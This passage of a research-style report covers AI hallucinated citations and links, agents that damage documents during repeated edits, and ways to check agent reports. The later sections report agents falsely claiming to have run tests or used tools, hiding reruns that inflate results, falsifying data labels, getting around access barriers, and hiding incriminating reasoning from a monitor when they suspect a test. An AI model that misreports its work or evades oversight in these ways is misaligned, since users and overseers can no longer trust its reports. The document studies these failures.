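Argon may not have lost any knowledge either, but may instead be declining some questions it could have answered, as GPT-5-mini did in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues. Telling Argon to make its best guess on every question would help settle this. If it has as much knowledge as Gemini 3.1 Pro, its accuracy should rise to at least that model's level.

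Training that rewards abstention should make a model guess less. TruthRL had this effect, though much more weakly in larger models than in smaller ones. TruthRL scores answers on correctness rather than on a judge's preference, so a similar gain in a product could come from outcome rewards without any RLHF. Supervised examples of abstaining can also reduce guessing, as can RLAIF if the AI judge checks facts.

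Ordinary preference feedback is a less likely explanation, because it made models less accurate in some tests by Chen and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues. These small experiments don't rule out a benefit, because a leading developer may collect much better feedback, for example by giving judges more time and a search tool.

Effort settings add more uncertainty. Carbon's hallucination rate rises from 4% at medium effort to 11% at high effort with no new training, a larger gap than some training methods produce. The GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra results also come from different effort settings. Fortune reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives the highest score at any effort for each evaluation, so two scores for the same model may come from different settings.

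Developers also have a commercial reason to reduce guessing, whichever training method they use. In the latest version of its overall Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination a weight of 5%. Suppose Carbon guessed on another 1% of the questions and got half of those guesses right. Its accuracy would rise by 0.5 percentage points, adding 0.05 to the index, but its hallucination rate would rise by about 1.3 points, subtracting about 0.07. With Carbon's scores, a guess improves the index only if its chance of being right is above about 58%.

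That is close to the scoring Kalai and colleagues recommend, and it may have encouraged developers to train models to abstain, but it wouldn't have encouraged them to use preference feedback in particular.

Products that can search are even harder to analyse. If an assistant gives fewer false answers after an update, its developer may have improved the search engine, taught the model to search more often, or taught it to read the results better. GPT-5 gave fewer false answers than o3 even with browsing turned off, so search can't be the only cause of its improvement. But this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from preference training, because the models also differ in other ways, including their pretraining and outcome rewards.

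These product figures can't show which stage of training made some assistants guess less, because none of them comes from testing one model just before and just after RLHF or RLAIF, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.

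## False facts and citations in long documents

An assistant that gets 99% of its claims right will still put errors in most long reports. Suppose a report makes 200 factual claims and each has a 1% chance of being false. On average, two will be false. The chance that all 200 are true is 0.99^200, or 13%, so the chance of at least one false claim is 87%. For a 90% chance of no errors, the error rate would have to fall to about one claim in 1,900.

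Spot checks often miss false facts and citations in long documents. If two of a document's 200 claims are false and an editor checks 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one error is 19%.

The 87% figure depends on errors being independent, so that a mistake in one claim doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. In practice errors often come in groups, for example when a model misreads a table and takes five figures from it. Suppose the 200 claims form 40 groups of five, and each group has a 1% chance of being entirely wrong. The report still has two false claims on average, but the chance of at least one is only 33%, and a report with any false claims has at least five.

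Later claims can also build on an earlier error, which raises the total number of errors. If a market report overstates the number of households in a city, its forecasts of sales, staff and profit may all be wrong, even if every calculation is correct. If each false claim leads to an average of 0.5 more, the two original errors become 2 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …), or four. The chance of at least one error stays at 87%, because a report with no original error has nothing false to build on.

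### How often recent models invent references

References are among the easiest claims to check, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. They looked for every work it cited and found that 55% of the citations were fake. In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024) found that GPT-4 invented 28.6% of its references and Google's Bard 91.4%. They counted a reference as invented if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong.

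In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) tested whether 50 widely cited findings about language models, including the 55% figure, still hold. For each finding, they ran the same set-up on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They then fitted a trend line to estimate how much of the original effect remained by September 30, 2026. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

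By that standard, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had become stronger. The finding about fake citations was among those that had expired. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references when Queen and Zou gave them the 2023 prompts, though some other models still did. Turner (2026), in a post also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the rate for the leading models as "at or approaching zero".

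A model can meet the threshold for "expired" and still invent references. The threshold is a fifth of 55%, or 11%, which is about four references in a list of 40. Queen and Zou also class hallucination in niche subjects as weakened, not expired, so a model whose references are all real may still get specialist facts wrong.

Much of the published research gives an outdated picture of these error rates. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 15.6 months old when the results appeared online.

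### Invented references in published papers

While the best models were improving, invented references were becoming more common in research papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from a sample of PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. The audit worked as follows:

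1. Software extracts the title of each reference and searches for it in two large databases of academic work. This finds a match for 95.1% of references.
2. GPT-4o-mini removes entries that probably aren't academic references, and the researchers correct titles that the software had extracted badly. This leaves 1.54% without a match.
3. The researchers look for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.
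4. They compare the share that still has no match with the share before language models came into wide use, and attribute only the increase to hallucination.

The last step matters because bibliographies contained non-existent works long before ChatGPT. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* cites an estimate that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it, with the rest probably copying the reference from someone else's bibliography. The databases also miss some real works. If 1% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.4% had none in 2025, the estimate would be that AI invented 0.4% of the 2025 references, but it would not show which ones.

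By August 2025 the estimated share of invented references was 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Across the four repositories, this amounted to about 12,700 invented references in one month. The data end in August, so Zhao and colleagues assumed that the trends continued to December when they estimated a total of 146,932 for the year.

AI is very likely the main cause of the increase, even if the exact total is uncertain. The share of citations without a match was fairly stable until late 2022, then rose sharply, and it was higher in papers whose wording showed more signs of AI use. Some of the increase could have another cause, such as authors citing more works that the databases don't cover.

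Most of the affected papers have only a few such references. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This pattern is consistent with authors accepting a few suggestions from an assistant without looking them up. Reviewers and editors don't catch most of these references. When Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

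### Why both findings can be true

Zhao and colleagues audited published work, whereas Queen and Zou measured model output. The audit's data end in August 2025, more than a year before the newest models in Queen and Zou's study came out. Authors also don't always use the newest model, and a paper may appear months after they draft its bibliography.

An assistant that writes a bibliography from memory cannot confirm that a work exists, but having a search tool doesn't guarantee good references either. *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025) reports that models with web access were still inventing economics papers in spring 2025. Academic search tools such as Elicit, Consensus and Undermind do much better, and almost none of the 100 references Tay tested from such tools were false. These tools retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary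 software, so their reliability doesn't depend on the model having learned to cite accurately.

The percentages also have different denominators. The 0.39% for arXiv covers all references, including those that authors found themselves. If AI had suggested a fifth of them and nobody had checked its suggestions, a model that invented just 2% of them would produce about that figure. Better models will therefore reduce the number of invented references only if they improve faster than unchecked use of them grows.

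An invented reference can also outlast the model that wrote it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them, with no other sign that they exist. A person or an assistant who looks one up may take the entry as confirmation that the work is real.

*When Generated Information Returns* (2026) tested a similar loop, in which models wrote articles over several rounds. In one comparison, a false claim about a venue appeared without being rejected in six of eight final articles. When the models could also see earlier generated articles, it appeared in all eight, even though the original source was no longer available, but the number explicitly endorsing it fell from two to none. The sample is small, but the result suggests that repetition can keep an error appearing in new articles without making models more confident in it.

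### Post-training and invented citations

None of these studies shows how training on feedback affects citations. The closest evidence is *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), which compared open models before and after post-training. Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. If judges prefer answers with sources but don't open them, a model gets the same reward for an invented source as for a real one.

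Naboulsi tested models with between 8 billion and 72 billion parameters on 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine, a third of which had no correct citation. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% in the pretrained models to 56.7% in the post-trained ones. Some of the rates are probably too high, because the AI judge's web search worked poorly for part of the study and the judge failed to confirm some real works.

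Asking for citations sharply increased invention in the post-trained models but reduced it in the three original pretrained models. The difference between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points. Asking for an equally long answer, without asking for citations, increased invention less, so length doesn't explain the whole effect.

Post-trained models may invent more sources because they are better at following instructions. When asked for citations, they supply them, even if they have to make them up, whereas a pretrained model that ignores the request can't invent many. This is a simpler explanation than feedback having taught the models to invent sources, and Naboulsi accepts that it could account for the results. Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would increase invention most on the questions that most encouraged it, but this didn't happen.

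In another experiment, Naboulsi trained a preference model on surface features of citations, such as their number, but not on whether the cited works existed. It scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A judge who counted sources without opening them would therefore favour such answers. Testing whether real feedback has this effect would require training the same model with different rewards, as Wei and colleagues did for abstention.

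The low rates for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 suggest that post-trained assistants can avoid inventing sources. We can't tell from these rates what fixed the problem. It may have been rewards based on checking long answers against documents, or better use of search.

### Whether the links in research reports work

A research agent runs many searches and then writes a long report with links to its sources. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links from two such agents and eight assistants with simpler search, using 100 research questions in English and Chinese. If a link didn't work, they looked for a copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. If the archive had no copy, they counted the link as hallucinated.

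These are the results for both agents and three of the assistants. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| | Links per answer | Hallucinated links | Hallucinated links per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 113 | 13.3% | about 15 |
| OpenAI deep research | 41 | 3.5% | about 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | about 16 | 4.8% | about 0.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | about 17 | 3.2% | about 0.6 |
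| GPT-4o search preview | about 4 | 8.8% | about 0.3 |

OpenAI's agent hallucinated a much smaller share of its links than GPT-4o did, but it produced about four times as many hallucinated links per answer because it cited many more pages. If errors were independent, about 77% of its reports would contain at least one hallucinated link.

Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, which is doubtful because a real page that the archive never copied would count as hallucinated once it went offline. The systems are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

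Rao and colleagues suggest an explanation for the gap between the two agents. OpenAI's agent may have been limited to links it had visited, while Google's may have combined parts of several addresses into new ones. They couldn't confirm this without access to the systems. If they are right, a simple rule in the surrounding software could prevent many false links without further training.

They also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and two newer models a tool that checks whether links work, and let them correct their answers to 435 expert questions. The share of links the tool classed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it or requests failed, but a further check suggested most of those pages were available.

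The smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but benefited less. As with search, a tool helps only if the model acts on its results, and GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, in some cases for up to 14 rounds. It finished with 7.5% of its links still broken.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the sentence citing it. A model that replaces a dead link with a live but irrelevant one would pass the test that Rao and colleagues used without helping the reader.

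*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) gives an example. Illingworth had co-written a study of poetry workshops on environmental change and asked Claude to summarise it. Claude said the paper had shown that poetry improves memory by 27%. The paper didn't study memory and contains no such figure, but because it exists, searching for its title would not have revealed the error.

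Other cases require more knowledge of the subject. Caulfield, in *Differences in link hallucination and source comprehension across different large language models*, found a citation that badly misrepresented a real trial of ADHD treatments. The trial compared several treatments with ordinary community care, which usually included stimulants. A reader who assumed the comparison group was untreated could easily draw the wrong conclusion about medication, even after opening the paper.

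Tests that check whether a cited source supports the claim find far more errors than tests that check only whether the source exists. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search still hallucinated in about 30% of cases on HalluHard, the test of follow-up questions in specialist fields. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools, even though these tools search a database of cases before answering. These tests used questions and answers rather than full research reports, so the rate for a long report could be higher or lower.

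A reference to a real paper can still contain wrong details. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, to write bibliography entries for 931 papers, and found errors across the entries' fields. A wrong title or author can make a real paper hard to find, while a wrong page number does little harm.

AI checkers have the same difficulty with support. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test on faulty legal citations, in which GPT-5 could search legal databases and the web repeatedly before reaching a verdict:

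| Type of error | Share that GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 100% |
| The case name doesn't match | 97.1% |
| The citation misrepresents the case | 84.0% |
| The quotation is wrong | 82.6% |

Suppose a set of legal briefs contains 10 citations to invented cases and 50 that misrepresent real ones. At these rates, the checker would find all 10 invented cases and 42 misrepresentations. The eight it missed would all cite real cases, which a busy reader is less likely to question. The table leaves out false alarms, which take time to investigate and could lead people to ignore the checker.

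Software can look up a title in seconds, but to check whether a source supports a claim, it has to find the relevant passage and compare its meaning with the claim. The passage may, for example, describe a possibility that the report presents as a fact. Zhao and colleagues think such misuse of real sources is more common than invented references and harder to detect. Their audit counts only non-existent titles, so it does not measure this problem.

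### Consequences in court and consulting

Courts have dealt with invented citations since at least 2023, when a New York judge sanctioned lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief with fake cases from ChatGPT. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin now keeps a public database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, put the number of court cases with sanctions at over 2,000 in October 2026. That number may include cases where a judge noted the error but imposed no penalty. It also doesn't measure how often lawyers file invented citations, because nobody knows how many go unnoticed.

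Correcting a document doesn't necessarily rid it of false citations. Masnick (2026) reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, submitted a brief that cited fake cases, and that their corrected version contained more of them.

Deloitte Australia agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report on welfare compliance. The report had cited works that didn't exist and included a made-up quotation attributed to a court judgment. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, which was then more than a year old. In a TechRadar article, Hale (2026) described similar problems in a KPMG report about AI.

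According to Tay, arXiv will ban authors for a year if a paper shows clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as hallucinated references. The rule gives authors a strong reason to confirm that their sources exist, but a moderator would have to read the sources to notice that a real paper doesn't support the claim it's cited for.

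## Agents that misreport their work or damage the files they edit

An agent can write a document in which every fact is true and still misreport how it made the document. For example, it may say that it ran tests it never ran. An agent may also change a price it wasn't asked to change, and readers will often miss this because the new price looks as plausible as the old one.

### Claims about work that never happened

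One way to test for false claims about work is to ask a model about an image that isn't there. In tests for the August 2025 release of GPT-5, OpenAI took questions about charts from scientific papers and removed the charts. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Even if such an answer is right by luck, it falsely implies that the model looked at the chart.

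OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two related tests. In the first, the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but its search tool is unavailable. OpenAI counts how often the model's final message doesn't mention that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

The second test checks the model's final report on a coding task for misleading statements, such as claims that it completed an action, verified a result or started work in the background when it hadn't. Sol's rate was four times Astra's.

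OpenAI chose coding tasks that tend to draw out this behaviour and designed the search test so that a tool was missing. It also left out the standard instructions that its products use to prevent such deception. The tests can therefore show which model is more prone to misreporting, but not how often either model misreports in ordinary use.

### How a reward can produce a false report

Suppose a grader sees only an agent's final report and approves 80% of reports containing "all tests passed" but only 40% of those containing "I couldn't run the tests". If the tests won't run, the agent gets twice as much reward on average by claiming that they passed.

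Now suppose the grader compares a share c of the reports with a record of what the agent did, and gives a false claim a reward of 0 when it catches one. The false claim then earns an average of

0.8 × (1 − c)

The honest report still earns 0.4, so it has the higher expected reward only if the grader checks more than half of the reports. If the grader gives −3 instead of 0 for a false claim it catches, checking about 11% of reports is enough.

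Outcome rewards can also lead agents to misreport their work, even without a grader who prefers complete-looking reports. These rewards usually give nothing for abstaining, so a model with a broken search tool can earn a reward by guessing but not by admitting that the search failed. When the reward depends only on tests of the finished code, nothing in the training discourages a false report.

The best controlled evidence for this is the experiment by Yin and colleagues, in which outcome training made a small model much more likely to claim or invent the use of missing tools. No comparable experiment has isolated the cause in OpenAI's models. OpenAI says misaligned behaviour in coding occurs mostly because models are too eager to finish the task and interpret the user's instructions loosely, as one would expect if they were rewarded for finishing tasks.

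### Whether honest reporting carries over to new situations

Training against false reports is much less useful if the model learns to be honest only in situations like those it trained on. OpenAI says that Astra's improvements on several kinds of test provide "some evidence of generalization". The clearest evidence is about obeying restrictions rather than reporting honestly. OpenAI built two tests of this after it finished training Astra. In one, an agent meets a barrier such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of attempts, and Astra in 19%.

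OpenAI doesn't say when it built the broken-search and coding tests, or whether Astra's training included similar tasks. The tests are therefore weaker evidence that honest reporting carries over to tasks unlike those in training.

A broader test used 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI replayed each conversation up to the last turn, had Sol and Astra each continue from there, and used an AI monitor to flag bad behaviour. Minor flags, which include overstated confidence and false claims of success, fell from 19.5% of tasks for Sol to 13.6% for Astra. The tasks were real and not chosen to provoke dishonesty, so this smaller improvement is probably a better guide to everyday work than the fourfold and tenfold differences.

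Some of that fall in flags may also have come from misbehaviour becoming harder to detect. The monitor judged the models' behaviour from their written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there.

Astra may also behave better when it treats a task as a possible test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But with Astra at maximum effort, about half of Apollo's samples contained reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how well aligned Astra is.

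Even if the improvement is real, it doesn't show which training step caused it. OpenAI says it changed everything from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

### Research write-ups that overstate the results

An agent can also mislead without making a false statement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a better way of training language models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human-developed one that neither model had seen.

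Sol achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch adjusted for its slower training and excluded out-of-scope improvements. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reported better results because they had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from chance variation.

Repeating runs can make a useless method look good. If a method has no effect but its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, a single run will show no gain on average, but the best of ten runs will show an average gain of about 1.5 points. Readers can allow for this only if they know about the other nine runs.

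In the transcripts, both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's write-up left them out.

The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. Owen and Bye say the first two models' write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so checking each sentence for factual errors could have missed the exaggeration. Epoch later ran the task with GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human paper in training. Astra partly rebuilt the human method and searched the provided code for the method's abbreviation, but its write-up didn't mention the method.

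An agent can also disclose everything and still overstate its conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one paper a 2 and the other a 1.

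For the second paper, the agent had to find a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built to handle. It tested six statistics computed from inside the model, found that none gave an advantage, and concluded that no internal signal would. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". An AI reviewer that the agent consulted had made the same objection. The agents in this study generally responded to such criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than running better experiments.

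Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had dropped more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. The agents' overstatement therefore looks like poor judgement, unlike the undisclosed reruns in Epoch's test. Penalising concealment during training wouldn't teach a model how much evidence a conclusion needs.

Both studies are small. Kirgis and colleagues tested only two research questions, and their graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They got a similar result when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software.

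### Damage from repeated edits

Agents can also damage a document that was correct when they received it. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this by asking a model to make an edit, then giving it a second instruction that should exactly undo the first. In one example, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result is equivalent to the original.

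The DELEGATE-52 benchmark covers 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, music notation and Python code. It uses real documents of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, along with related files that the model doesn't need. Each trial consists of ten round trips, each made up of an edit and a second edit that reverses it. The model starts all 20 edits in new sessions, with no memory of earlier ones.

After each round trip, software extracts the content of the document and compares it with the original. For a recipe, the score is

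similarity = 0.4 × ingredients + 0.4 × steps + 0.2 × tips

If the ingredients score 0.75 and everything else is intact, the recipe scores 0.90. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing the 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't.

These are the average scores for four of the 19 models. The last column gives the share of trials in which the document's score fell by 10 points or more in at least one round trip, which Laban and colleagues call a critical failure.

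| | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Trials with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The first three models lost an average of about 25% of the content. Spread evenly, the loss would be about 1.4% per edit, but critical failures accounted for over 80% of it. Many round trips did almost no damage, and then a single one caused a loss of 10 to 30 points or more.

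An agent that makes a few good edits can still fail later, so its work needs continued checking. GPT-5.4 had a critical failure in the first round trip in 13.9% of trials. About 48% of the remaining trials had one later.

Weaker models damage documents mostly by deleting content, which a reader may notice because the document gets shorter, while stronger models mostly leave the content in place but introduce errors into it.

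The models damaged longer documents more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000. Tasks that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging it, did more damage than local changes. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly.

Under this design, a model could score 100% by returning every document unchanged. Laban and colleagues had an AI judge classify about 12,400 edits, and it found that the models had attempted at least part of the task in 94% of them. About 17% of the edits were partial attempts, which are easier to undo, so the scores may slightly understate the damage.

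A more important limitation is that few people would let an assistant make 20 large edits without looking at the document. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a response to public discussion of the paper, describes the benchmark as a stress test that doesn't measure how well products complete users' tasks. The results also cover only models released by spring 2026. OpenAI's score rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so current models may well do much better.

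### Whether tools prevent the damage

Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by an average of 6 percentage points after 20 edits. Tools should in principle have helped, because an agent that can run code can change one line without rewriting the rest of the file. GPT-5.4, the best of the four, scored 68.3% with the tools, only 3 points lower than without them.

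One reason may be that the models often didn't use the tools for precise changes. GPT-4.1 ran code for only 10% of its edits and GPT-5.4 for 45%, and they mostly wrote out files for the rest. The agents also had to process two to five times as much text, and models tend to be less accurate with more text. The tasks required understanding the content, so a short program could rarely do the whole job.

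This set-up was basic, and Laban and colleagues say a better one might do more. Microsoft says current products can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools, but gives no figures for how much. *DocOps* (2026) gives some reason for caution. It tested several combinations of model and agent software on files in their original formats, and performance fell substantially when a task had many dependent steps or required the agent to preserve the file's structure.

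Further training might help more. Laban and colleagues suggest using their tasks for reinforcement learning, with a reward for restoring the original document. The model would also need to be rewarded for carrying out the edit, because otherwise it could get the maximum reward by changing nothing.

### Tests of finished office work

Tests of office work usually measure the quality of the finished file. In GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, professionals compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. Graders in such a comparison can tell which file a client would rather receive, but they can't reliably tell whether the agent did what it said it did, or whether it altered something they had no reason to check.

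An AI grader can miss damage to a document even when it has the original for comparison. Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate from 0 to 100 how closely an edited document matched the original in meaning. For documents whose length had changed by no more than 20%, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.47 with the benchmark's scores. AI judges tended to overrate damaged documents because the documents looked similar to the originals.

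That experiment didn't include human graders, who might do better with enough time. But in a study by Wen and colleagues, human judges working under time limits missed many errors even in short programs. If graders' preferences become the reward in training, a model may learn to produce polished files without learning to preserve their contents.

Grading work against a detailed list of requirements can reveal more problems. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on Epoch's own work, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded them by the standards Epoch applies to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision, but it had already removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably.

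In one task, Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Checking the 22% figure against the data would have confirmed it, because those runs did fail. To find the mistake, someone had to look at how Astra had set up the experiment.

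In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models on Epoch's tasks, and none met Epoch's standard either.

### Checking reports against logs

The software that runs an agent's tool calls can record each call and its result. Because the model doesn't write this log, a checker can use it to test the agent's account of its work:

1. List every claim in the final report about something the agent did.
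2. Find the tool calls that each claim would require.
3. Compare the claim with the results of those calls.
4. Flag any claim with no matching call or with a different result.

An agent might report that it ran all 40 tests and confirmed the prices on a supplier's website. If the log shows only 12 tests and no visit to the website, both claims are false. Ordinary software can do most of the comparison between report and log if the agent has to cite a log entry number for each claim.

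The checker should also look for important events in the log that the report leaves out. This would have exposed the repeated training runs in Epoch's experiment, since the log would contain many runs while the write-up gave only the best results. It would also help catch problems that an agent notices but doesn't report. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) gave coding agents projects whose instruction files were out of date. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Haiku often noted while working that the folders no longer matched the instructions, but only one final report mentioned the mismatch. No agent in the study corrected the instructions or suggested doing so.

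A complete log can show that an agent opened a page, but not that it understood the page. It also wouldn't have corrected the conclusion that the agent drew from six statistics, because the agent had reported those statistics accurately.

### Comparing versions of a file

A standard file comparison is often enough to catch unrequested changes in a small edit. If a user asks for a new payment date in clause 12 of a contract, the comparison should show one changed line. A change in clause 4 would stand out, even if the new wording looked reasonable. The software running the agent can also reject any change outside the part the user asked the agent to edit.

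Comparing files line by line works poorly when an agent reorganises a whole document, because almost every line moves. Software then has to compare the content, as DELEGATE-52 does. For example, if an agent splits a ledger of 400 payments into ten files, a program can check that the files still contain 400 payments and that the amounts have the same total.

Those two checks would catch a missing payment but not two swapped amounts. Since stronger models tend to corrupt content rather than delete it, the program should compare each payment's date, recipient and amount with the original. If the user also asked for the amounts in euros, the program can convert the original amounts itself and compare the results with the agent's.

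Checks like these are harder to write for prose. Laban and colleagues had to build separate comparison software for each of their 52 fields, and mostly chose documents with a regular structure. Changing one word in a report can change the meaning of a sentence, as when "may reduce costs" becomes "will reduce costs". A file comparison will highlight that word if the rest of the paragraph is unchanged, but if the agent has rewritten the paragraph, someone has to read both versions to find the change.
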